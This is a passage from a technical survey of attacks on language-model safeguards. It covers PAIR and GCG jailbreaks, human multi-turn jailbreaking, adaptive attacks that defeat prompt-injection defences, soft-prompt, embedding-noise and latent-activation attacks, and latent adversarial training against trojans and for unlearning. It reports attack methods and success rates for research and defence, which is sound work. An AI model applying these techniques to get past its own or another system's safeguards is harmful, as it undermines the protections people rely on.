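The attacker can therefore refer to all its earlier attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. With each prompt, the attacker writes a short assessment of how that prompt improves on earlier ones. Its standing instructions come in three versions, one each for role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, all with examples.

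After a failed attempt, GCG has only the loss and its gradient to work from, whereas PAIR's attacker can read the target's reply. Refusals often include a reason, so if the target refuses because of a request's purpose, for example, the attacker can invent a different one.

### Why a few dozen queries can suffice

PAIR sends at most 90 prompts per request, in 30 separate conversations of up to three prompts each, compared with GCG's 256,000 strings. It needs so few because its candidates start out much better. The language model that writes them has learned from human writing how people persuade and deceive, and each new prompt can take a completely different approach.

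If every prompt had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker would need 20 prompts on average, and at least one of 90 prompts would work 99% of the time. Real success rates are lower because some requests are much harder than others, so after one prompt fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

Iterative refinement contributes less to PAIR's success than one might expect from its name. When Chao and colleagues let each conversation run for up to 12 rounds, the first or second prompt was most likely to succeed. In conversations of more than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Leaving out the written assessments lowered success on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, but leaving out the examples lowered it to 76%. The role-play instructions produced 82 of the 88 successful prompts in the main experiment on Vicuna. Much of PAIR's strength therefore comes from ideas that people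 put into its instructions.

A more capable attacker isn't always better. Against Vicuna, the open-weight model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, and a copy of the much smaller Vicuna succeeded on 78%. GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 69%, perhaps because its safety training interfered with writing attacks.

### The original results

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR with 100 harmful requests on seven models, all of which newer ones have since replaced.

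| Target | Success rate (%) | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0 | – |

On the same requests, GCG succeeded 56% of the time against Vicuna and 2% against Llama-2. The judge missed nearly half of the successful attacks in an expert-labelled sample, so the true rates for both methods were probably higher.

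The "twenty queries" in the paper's title reflects only the easier requests, since the averages leave out those on which PAIR failed. If every failure used all 90 queries, PAIR used about 22 queries per success on Vicuna, 121 on GPT-4 and 2,200 on Llama-2. Even 2,200 is less than a hundredth of GCG's query budget for one request. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, while GCG needed nearly two hours on a powerful graphics processor.

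PAIR's prompts also transferred fairly well. Of those that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's strings, although GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5. A perplexity filter reduced PAIR's success on Vicuna only from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. On GPT-3.5, however, the same filter cut PAIR's success from 51% to 17%, so fluent prompts can still be blocked. PAIR wrote these prompts against the unprotected model, before the filter was added. An attacker who could see which prompts the filter blocked might have done better.

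### One suffix for every question

PAIR normally tailors each prompt to one request, but Che and colleagues required every attack to be universal. In their version, an attacker model such as Llama 3 8B writes a single suffix, which the software appends to every question in a training set. The unlearned model answers the questions, and the attacker then receives the percentage of correct answers and a fixed instruction to improve the suffix.

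This change removes most of what made PAIR efficient. The attacker can no longer rewrite a question or build a story around it. It also never receives the replies, so it has no way to distinguish a refusal from a misunderstanding or a wrong letter. The score it does receive is noisy. On the study's 64 questions, random guessing typically scores about five percentage points above or below 25%, and that variation could easily hide a small improvement. The study's version used 1,920 forward passes, enough to try about 30 suffixes on 64 questions each.

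The change made sense for a multiple-choice test, where a reply may be a single letter with nothing to interpret. But a low score for this version is weak evidence about how well the original PAIR would draw out knowledge in free-form answers.

Che and colleagues also wrote a universal prompt by hand. After trying various wordings, they chose a short prefix that presents the questions as part of a reference text whose answers experts have verified, without arguing with the model or asking it to ignore its training. The prefix probably relies on next-token prediction, since correct answers are more likely to follow a claim that experts have checked them. Che and colleagues list the method as using zero forward passes, which leaves out the trial and error that produced the prefix. One prefix from one research team is a very small sample of what human attackers can do.

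### Rephrasing questions for unlearned models

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested what knowledge simple rewording can recover after unlearning, without any search. They rewrote WMDP-Bio questions as conversations or poems, translated them, and removed technical terms or replaced them with variables. They also put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before unchanged questions. They tried these changes on eight unlearning techniques and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3).

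Most of the changes recovered little, but Hindi filler defeated ELM (erasure of language memory), which trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and ELM reduced this to around 30%. Putting Hindi filler before the questions raised the score to 57.3%, restoring more than three-quarters of the original model's advantage over guessing. Filler can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

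Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi worked so well, but they suggest that the unusual tokens may disrupt the pattern that ELM learned to suppress. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. The probes did much better on the ELM model when the filler was present, so the filler changed the model's internal processing as well as its choice of letter.

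Random misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, held up against all the rewordings. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were a single letter from A to D, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues counted the rest as guesses with 25% accuracy, which gives about 31% overall. The higher accuracy on properly formatted answers might mean that the model kept some knowledge that its badly formatted answers hid. But accuracy was much the same when they ignored the model's written answers and took whichever of the four letters it assigned the highest probability, and probes found no meaningful information either.

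Representation rerouting, which trains a model to send its activations on the forbidden topic in an unrelated direction, also resisted the rewordings, as did a technique called PB&J. Like RMU, both left the models' general abilities largely intact. Four other techniques also resisted the rewordings, including gradient difference and TAR (tamper attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. But these four lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so part of their resistance may come from damage to the model as a whole.

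Jang and colleagues' prompts don't establish their claim that RMU removes knowledge robustly, because each was a fixed change that didn't adapt to the model's responses. An earlier experiment had already shown that people could get more knowledge out of an RMU model by talking to it.

### Conversations with skilled attackers

That experiment was part of a larger comparison of people and algorithms in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and a multi-turn jailbreak takes several messages. Most of the testers had tested at least three leading language models before release. They worked through a chat window and could not see the model's probabilities or edit its replies.

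A tester had up to 30 minutes to attempt each of 240 harmful requests. If the tester got only part of the content, a second tester started from scratch, without knowing what the first had tried. Another person reviewed each apparent success, and a rejection led to one more attempt. GPT-4o made the final check. The targets were four models with defences against which automated attacks had very low reported success rates.

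On the three models with public weights, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, including PAIR, GCG and AutoPrompt. The combined rate counted a request as a success if any of the six attacks worked. On the fourth model, CYGNET, the testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried. Those two figures come from different set-ups, but the ranking of the defences also changed. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than representation rerouting, yet the human testers broke it more often. Successful conversations took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

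To test the RMU model, Li, Han and colleagues rewrote 43 WMDP-Bio questions as open-ended ones. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so they worked without a time limit, for 240 hours in total. They recovered answers to about 11 more questions than the six automated attacks combined. They still did worse against RMU than against any of the refusal defences, perhaps because it is hard to steer a technical conversation or recognise a wrong answer without knowing the subject.

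The comparison doesn't isolate human skill, because people could hold a conversation, while each automated attempt was a single message. About 92% of the successful conversations about harmful requests took more than one turn. Conversation lets an attacker split a request into steps that each look harmless and use the model's earlier answers as context for the next. PAIR starts a new conversation with its target after each failed attempt. Algorithms can also hold conversations. Che and colleagues ran a proprietary multi-turn attack called Cascade as an extra test, though their main attacks were all single-turn. Li, Han and colleagues also ran the automated attacks with default settings, without adapting them to each defence.

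### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested defences against attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers were testing defences with old lists of prompts or with generic algorithms given little computing power. They attacked 12 published defences, choosing and tuning a method for each, with no tight limit on computing power.

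Two of their methods resemble PAIR. In one, a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and is updated to favour the kinds that worked. The other keeps a population of prompts and has a language model write variations on the most successful. They also used a gradient-based attack, but found such methods unreliable on text and generally recommend searching in ordinary language instead.

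| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate models that screen messages | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% on three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Hidden checks unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

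Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's, for instance, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Ten of the 12 tests concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else, such as an email. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against attempts to make the model answer harmful requests.

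Circuit Breakers, also called representation rerouting, was one of the defences in the experiment by Li, Han and colleagues. There, six standard algorithms did much worse than people, but an algorithm that learned from its attempts succeeded on every request. The gap between people and automation therefore depends partly on how much effort goes into the automation.

People still outperformed automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases that both sides attempted, people succeeded on 100% and the automated search on 69%. A case counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so one search algorithm was compared with the best of many people. This is still the right comparison for a developer, because a public model also faces many attackers.

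### Hours of expert work on recent models

For the best-protected commercial models, the time an expert needs to break the safeguards is now a more useful measure than the success rate, because the success rate is nearly always 100%. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The testers attacked two leading models, released six months apart, to get answers about biological misuse. Breaking the earlier model's safeguards took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later model's took more than seven hours and a new attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

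The improvement varies, even within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much a developer invests in defences, and found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

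In 2026 tests, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

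Automated testing made the next model, GPT-5.6, look safer than human testing did. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that recombined known prompt techniques into several hundred thousand attacks on four leading models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one that worked in every field cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. The toolkit found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. But Penligent, a security company, reports that, according to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

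The two results don't directly conflict, because OpenAI fixed the reported weaknesses before release and FAR.AI tested the released model. But the toolkit could only recombine techniques its makers already knew, and FAR.AI notes that for some models an expert who learned from the results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that its safety testing used human experts and more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated searches.

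Automated methods are also getting better at breaking the best-defended systems, which is the hardest part of the task. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced one that produces universal jailbreaks for these systems. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

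## Perturbing the embeddings of the prompt

The attacks described so far all produce text. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can instead change the embeddings, which are the vectors that the model computes from the text. The first layer receives only these embeddings, one per token. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes them as a control surface, because changing them can steer the output while the visible prompt stays the same. The paper adjusts them to make replies safer, but an attacker can also adjust them to make replies harmful.

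### Soft prompts and the objective

An attacker can alter the embeddings of the words already in the prompt or add vectors, called a soft prompt, before or after them. Developers use soft prompts in prompt tuning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) defines a soft prompt as a table of *L* × *d* numbers, where *L* is the number of added vectors and *d* is the length of each. Training changes these numbers but not the model's weights. For Llama-3-8B, 20 added vectors contain 81,920 numbers, about one for every 100,000 weights.

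Let **E** be the embeddings of the prompt, **δ** the change to them, and *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>m</sub> the target response. The attacker looks for the **δ** that minimises

*L*(**δ**) = −Σ log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | **E** + **δ**, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>), subject to ‖**δ**‖<sub>2</sub> ≤ ε.

This is the loss from the token searches, with vectors in place of the suffix. The norm ‖**δ**‖<sub>2</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and ε is the largest norm allowed. For a soft prompt, the added vectors replace **δ**, and the attacker can limit their size or their distance from a starting point.

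The bound keeps the altered prompt close to the original, so the model still responds to the same request. It also limits how much new information the attacker can put into the vectors, and it lets a tester compare similar models under the same amount of stress. A tester who wants the worst case can leave the bound out, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) did in *Soft Prompt Threats*. They appended vectors to the prompt and changed all of them at every step, moving each number by the same small amount in whichever direction lowered the loss. This was the most stable of four kinds of gradient descent they tried.

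### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the vocabulary had only four tokens. Let the loss at the point (*x*, *y*) be (*x* − 0.6)² + (*y* − 0.4)², and let the prompt contain token A.

| Point | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0, 0) | 0.52 |
| Token B | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| Token C | (0, 1) | 0.72 |
| Token D | (1, 1) | 0.52 |
| After one gradient step from A | (0.30, 0.20) | 0.13 |
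| After two gradient steps from A | (0.45, 0.30) | 0.03 |

The lowest loss a token search can reach is 0.32, at B. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 reaches a lower loss after one step and keeps improving. If the bound is 0.4, the second step goes too far, because it ends 0.54 from A. Shrinking the change to a length of 0.4 gives (0.33, 0.22), where the loss is 0.10, still much lower than any token's.

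The advantage grows with the length of the string. Even with a vocabulary of only four tokens, 20 positions allow about a trillion strings, while one backward pass gives the direction in which to move each of the 20 vectors. A real model's loss is far less regular than this one, but the attacker can still make small improvements without jumping from token to token.

The example also shows why the resulting embeddings usually don't match any token. Tokens are isolated points, and gradient descent stops wherever the loss is low, so it would land exactly on a token only by coincidence. Rounding to the nearest token doesn't help here, because A is the nearest token to both points that gradient descent reached, and the loss at A is 0.52 again.

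### Between prompt and model

The attack counts as a manipulation of the model, even though it acts at the input, because no user can type these vectors. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to separate it from attacks on text, which is that different models receive the same text but each represents it internally in its own way.

Their mathematical argument uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input *x* into an internal vector φ(*x*) and outputs **w** · φ(*x*). The second uses the internal vector *Q*<sup>−1</sup>φ(*x*), where *Q* is an invertible matrix, and the weights *Q*<sup>T</sup>**w**, so its output is the same. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding **δ** to the internal vector changes the first output by **w** · **δ** and the second by **w** · *Q***δ**. If **w** and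 **δ** are both (1, 0) and *Q* is a quarter turn, the first output changes by 1 and the second by 0.

If the two networks are related by a random rotation, an attack designed for the first pushes the second in the wrong direction half the time. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the average size of its effect on the second is about 1% of its effect on the first. Real models trained on similar data aren't related by random rotations, so this exaggerates the difficulty of transferring an attack, but transfer has also been rare in experiments. Gupta and colleagues tuned universal soft prompts of 80 vectors on eight language models, then tried each on other models with embeddings of the same length. Hardly any made the other models' replies more harmful, and transfer worked only between models with closely aligned representations. A tester therefore generally has to repeat the attack on every model.

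A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors and feeds them to its language model along with the text, so a user who uploads a picture can influence some of those vectors without having the weights. Gupta and colleagues treat images as closer to perturbed representations than to text. This is consistent with two earlier studies in which adversarial images did not seem to transfer between vision-language models.

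### Breaking refusal training

Schwinn and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and two models protected by Circuit Breakers. They used requests from HarmBench and tried to make each model begin its response by agreeing to the request. When they used a separate soft prompt for each request, the attack succeeded every time on all five models and on the much larger Llama-3-70B.

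It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds per request on average. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN took 213 to 1,405 seconds, and none succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests to Llama-2 or 23.3% to either protected model. An attack with a handmade template for each model also reached 100% on the three unprotected models, but it took about 2,000 seconds per request and had no published template for the two protected models.

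One soft prompt tuned on half of the requests worked on 91.6% of the other half for Llama-2 and on more than 96% for both protected models. Schwinn and colleagues compared the soft prompt with fine-tuning Llama-2 by QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. After 50 steps, fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of the unseen requests. The soft prompt reached that rate after 9 steps, used less memory and needed no examples of harmful answers. However, the comparison used only one fine-tuning recipe, so it is weak evidence for ranking the two methods in general, and embedding attacks performed less well in TamperBench.

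Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens made the attack fail, but the altered model could still write attacks as text. Schwinn and colleagues applied a universal soft prompt to Llama-2 and had it write 200 jailbreak prompts for each new request. These succeeded on 43.6% of the requests. Without the soft prompt, Llama-2 generally declined to write them, and the success rate was zero.

The perfect scores depend partly on a generous criterion, which counted a request as broken if any of 20 replies, taken at intervals during the search, was harmful. Li and colleagues later retested the attack on Llama-2 and judged only one final reply per request. By that measure, it succeeded on 39.4% of HarmBench requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, 82.7% of the replies to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase, but two judges agreed that only 18.1% were harmful. Schwinn and colleagues had found that replies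 under attack had lower perplexity than normal ones. This suggests the replies were fluent, but repetitive text also has low perplexity.

### Recovering deleted information

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with short answers. The original model answered 19 correctly, and the unlearned model answered two. With the best soft prompt, the unlearned model answered 17 correctly. The target text used for tuning was only an agreement to answer, without the answer itself, so the vectors could not simply have been tuned to output the answer. When a soft prompt was tuned on a quarter of the questions, the model still answered 28.6% of the rest correctly.

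This is good evidence that the knowledge was still there, but it doesn't show that the attack restored nearly all of the model's ability. The original model had one try at each question, while the attack was counted as successful if the right answer appeared in any of 20 attempts. Drawing 100 random samples from the unlearned model, without any perturbation, recovered 27.8% of the answers, so much of the gain may have come from asking repeatedly.

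In another test, the models had learned and then unlearned facts about invented authors from a benchmark called TOFU. Schwinn and colleagues measured the word overlap between the replies and the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised it from 0.26–0.28 to 0.49–0.54.

More freedom to adjust the vectors didn't always help. On the Harry Potter questions, a single universal vector recovered 17 answers, while separate sets of 20 vectors, each set tuned to one question, recovered 11. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the vectors make the model produce the target opening without bringing out the answer.

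Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, object that soft prompts are too powerful for auditing unlearning. They used the supposedly forgotten text as the target. On the TOFU benchmark, about three added vectors were enough on average to make a model produce that text, whichever of seven unlearning methods they had applied. The original models, which had never been trained on the benchmark's invented authors, also needed about three. Producing the text under this attack was therefore no evidence that a model had ever been trained on it.

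They also made models output strings of random characters. One vector could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce more than 400. A string of 150 characters, each chosen from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. The attacker can therefore encode the message in the vector and use the model to decode it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these attacks misrepresent how well unlearning works. That conclusion follows for attacks whose target contains the forgotten text, but it applies less to Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, where the target left out the answer and the soft prompt worked on new questions.

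### One bounded perturbation for every question

Che and colleagues used a more restricted version in their 2025 study. They altered the embeddings of a fixed line that introduces the WMDP-Bio questions as multiple-choice biology questions. They bounded the size of the change and added no vectors. Like all their attacks, this one was universal.

The attacker tuned the embeddings of the introductory line on 64 questions, about 5% of the test. The line has about a dozen tokens, which gives the attacker roughly 50,000 numbers to adjust, more than enough to memorise the 64 answer letters. But memorising those letters would not help with the rest of the test. These restrictions weaken the attack, so its failure is weak evidence about what an unbounded soft prompt could do.

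The embedding attack used 600 forward and 600 backward passes. Che and colleagues' GCG attacks used only 10 to 50 backward passes but 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes. They also perturbed activations deeper in the model in the same way as the embeddings, again using 600 forward and 600 backward passes.

### Changing the words already in the prompt

The April 2026 attack by Li and colleagues changes the embeddings of the harmful request itself, without adding vectors. Earlier researchers may have avoided this because they feared destroying the request's meaning. Li and colleagues used a penalty instead of a hard bound, adding λ‖**δ**‖<sub>2</sub>² to the loss, where **δ** is the change to the embeddings and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The changes were small enough that rounding undid them.

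They compared the attack with Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts, GCG and BEAST on four models. The table gives the percentage of requests for which two judges agreed that the reply was harmful.

| Model | Existing embeddings, AdvBench | Soft prompt, AdvBench | Existing embeddings, HarmBench | Soft prompt, HarmBench | GCG, HarmBench | BEAST, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 33.4 | 21.9 | 43.8 |
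| Llama-2-7B | 71.7 | 49.2 | 45.6 | 39.4 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.1 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6 | 18.1 | 50.0 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 16.9 |

On AdvBench, GCG reached at most 37.5% and BEAST at most 24.6%. The new attack did best in every comparison, and its results varied much less from model to model. On HarmBench, 36% of requests failed on all four models, compared with 5% on AdvBench.

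It is less clear that changing the existing embeddings caused the lead. The attack ran up to four searches per request, and after each failure it switched to a longer target that also began a list or a titled document. The competing methods ran one search with one target. Measured by refusal phrases, the first search succeeded on only 21.7% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2, compared with 40.6% for the soft prompt and 55.4% for GCG. With all four searches, the attack's success rate rose to 59.6%. Refusal phrases are a poor measure, but an increase this large suggests that much of the advantage came from the retries and the new targets.

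The perturbation mostly preserved the request's meaning, with some odd exceptions. In one reply, Llama-2 agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. About 19% of all replies contained no refusal phrase but were rated harmless by both judges.

Li and colleagues warn that defences that look for strange suffixes would miss this attack because it doesn't change the visible prompt. However, anyone able to carry out the attack could usually run the model without such defences.

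### Random noise

Dubey and colleagues dropped the search in October 2026. They added independent random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, to the embeddings of the prompt and let the model answer. If the reply wasn't harmful, they drew new noise and tried again. The attack needs no gradients or target response.

They tested it on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a benchmark that draws on AdvBench and HarmBench. The attack eventually succeeded on every request to all six models. The table compares it with sending the plain request and with Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts, each with 20 runs per request.

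| Model | Success with no attack (%) | Success with soft prompt (%) | Success with noise (%) | Average noisy runs needed | Length of noise relative to embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 58 | 100 | 1.8 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 | 9.0 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56 | 88 | 100 | 1.4 | 2.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.06 |
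| Mistral-7B | 99 | 70 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.40 |

As with I-GCG, the result for Llama-3.1 is the clearest evidence. The plain requests also had 20 attempts each, so the noise did much more than give the model extra chances to answer. On Qwen2.5, 20 noisy runs overcame 93% of the refusals. The remaining seven requests took up to 160 runs, more than the other attacks had, but Dubey and colleagues report that extra runs did not help those attacks.

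Random noise is an inefficient way to lower a loss. For small changes to one 4,096-number embedding, noise typically affects the loss about 1/64 as much as the best perturbation of the same length. The noise attack compensates by using large perturbations, which on three of the models were more than twice as long as the embeddings they altered. Dubey and colleagues have no explanation for why the model still understands a request after such large changes. One possibility is that refusal training covers only a narrow region around ordinary prompts, while the model can understand requests outside that region.

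With too little noise, the models mostly refused, and as the noise grew, more replies became nonsense, endless repetition or text in another language. Dubey and colleagues chose the noise level for each model by trying several on a small sample of harmful requests. Once the level was set, the first success took less than a minute on average for every model.

Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and a person checked every one it marked as unsafe. Partial answers and harmful text repeated in a loop both counted as successes. Some of the requests were fairly mild. For example, only noise could get Llama-3.1 to answer requests for a treatment plan for AIDS, a guide to treating schizophrenia and a program that recommends investments.

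## Perturbing the model's hidden activations

A latent perturbation alters the prompt's vectors partway through the model, rather than before the first layer as an embedding attack does. The attacker runs the first few layers on the prompt as usual, adds a set of numbers to the activations at a chosen layer, and runs the remaining layers on the altered values.

### Acting after the first layers

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as two functions. The layers up to the chosen one form *f*, which turns the text *x* into activations, and the remaining layers form *g*, which turns activations into next-token probabilities. The attacked model computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + **δ**) instead of *g*(*f*(*x*)). As in an embedding attack, gradient descent tunes **δ** within a bound while the weights stay fixed.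 The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer because the attack changes nothing in the earlier layers.

Real prompts produce only some of the activations that *g* could receive, so a perturbation can put the model into states that no text would cause. If *x*′ is another prompt with the same number of tokens as *x*, setting **δ** = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) makes the model respond exactly as it would to *x*′. The worst unbounded perturbation is therefore at least as harmful as the worst prompt of that length. If testers could find it, they would have an upper bound on the harm those prompts can cause, which a search for prompts can't provide. But gradient descent may miss the worst perturbation, and a tight limit on the size of **δ** excludes most prompts, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe.

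All of this is also true of embeddings. The argument for perturbing later layers is that the early layers turn words into more compressed and abstract representations of concepts. A harmful behaviour might appear only after one rare phrase, which a tester would have to guess. Perturbing a later layer's activations in the right direction might produce the same behaviour without the phrase. Casper and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. It doesn't specify which layer to perturb, and they found their layers by trial.

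Che and colleagues perturbed the activations at layer 5 of their 32-layer Llama models. They applied a single perturbation of bounded length to the same introductory line as in their embedding attack. A token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so a line at the start of the prompt has the same activations at layer 5 whatever question follows. The attack therefore replaces one fixed block of numbers with another. The early layers process the question alongside the unaltered line, so the change affects the question's tokens only in later layers. To attack refusal training, Che and colleagues tuned the perturbation on examples of compliance with harmful requests.

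### Latent adversarial training

The attack comes from research on defence. In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to behave well under the attack. Latent adversarial training does this with perturbed activations. For each example, the software holds the weights fixed and searches for a damaging perturbation, then holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. If θ stands for the weights and *y*<sub>i</sub> for the desired response to *x*<sub>i</sub>, the objective is

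min<sub>θ</sub> Σ max<sub>‖**δ**<sub>i</sub>‖ ≤ ε</sub> *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + **δ**<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>).

Researchers had already used the idea on image classifiers, and Casper and colleagues applied it to language models of up to seven billion weights. They wanted to repair faults that developers haven't found, not to stop attackers who can alter activations. Their theory was that a model trained to withstand many internal disturbances will also withstand unfamiliar inputs.

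Casper and colleagues also tested the method on trojans, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in a model behind a trigger. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to output nonsense strings after certain keywords, then trained it further on clean text while perturbing either its embeddings or its layer 4 activations. The layer 4 perturbations removed the trojans better with one set of training text, but the embedding perturbations removed the same trojans better with another. In some runs, both kinds of training entrenched the trojans. The results were much more favourable for an image classifier and slightly favourable for a text classifier. They concluded that perturbing hidden activations usually helps but is less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and that they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

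In these experiments, the perturbation only had to push the model away from the desired response. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead pushed the model toward a specific harmful response, which is also what a safety tester wants to do. They perturbed only the activations of the prompt's tokens, at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate bound on the perturbation at each layer. The table shows the effect on Llama-3-8B, with replies graded by StrongREJECT.

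| Attack success (%) | Original model | After refusal training | After refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. The perturbations lowered the success rate of every attack that still worked after refusal training, but they also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.6 percentage points. The last column combines latent perturbations with embedding perturbations, so the improvement can't all be credited to the latent ones. On Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone, which brought every attack's success rate below 5%,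 leaving little room for latent perturbations to lower it further. The grader was also unreliable at such low rates, and in some cases most of the recorded successes may have been false alarms.

The method needed far less compute than a rival defence that trains on freshly made GCG suffixes, which took more than 700 times as many passes through the model for similar protection. But people could still jailbreak the hardened Llama-3, for instance by saying they were asking about a weapon out of interest in history.

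Sheshadri and colleagues reported their clearest gains on trojans. They took five models that gave harmful answers after a secret trigger and trained them to prefer harmless answers, without using the trigger. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the average score with the trigger present was −10.1 at the start, −4.3 after ordinary training and 2.5 after training with latent perturbations.

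Latent perturbations improved unlearning, and part of the gain survived a later attack. Zephyr-7B scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio. An unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set reduced this to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations reduced it to 26.9%, close to guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained each model repeatedly on just two passages from the forget set. The score rose to 63.0% for the model unlearned without perturbations and 55.4% for the one unlearned with them. Averaged over two unlearning methods and two subjects, this retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without perturbations and 59.9% with them.

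Che and colleagues found no such benefit on Llama-3-8B when they compared the best version of the unlearning method RMU with the best version of RMU plus latent training.

| WMDP-Bio score (%) | RMU | RMU with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 26 | 32 |
| After the best input-space attack | 34 | 39 |
| After the best model-manipulation attack | 57 | 64 |

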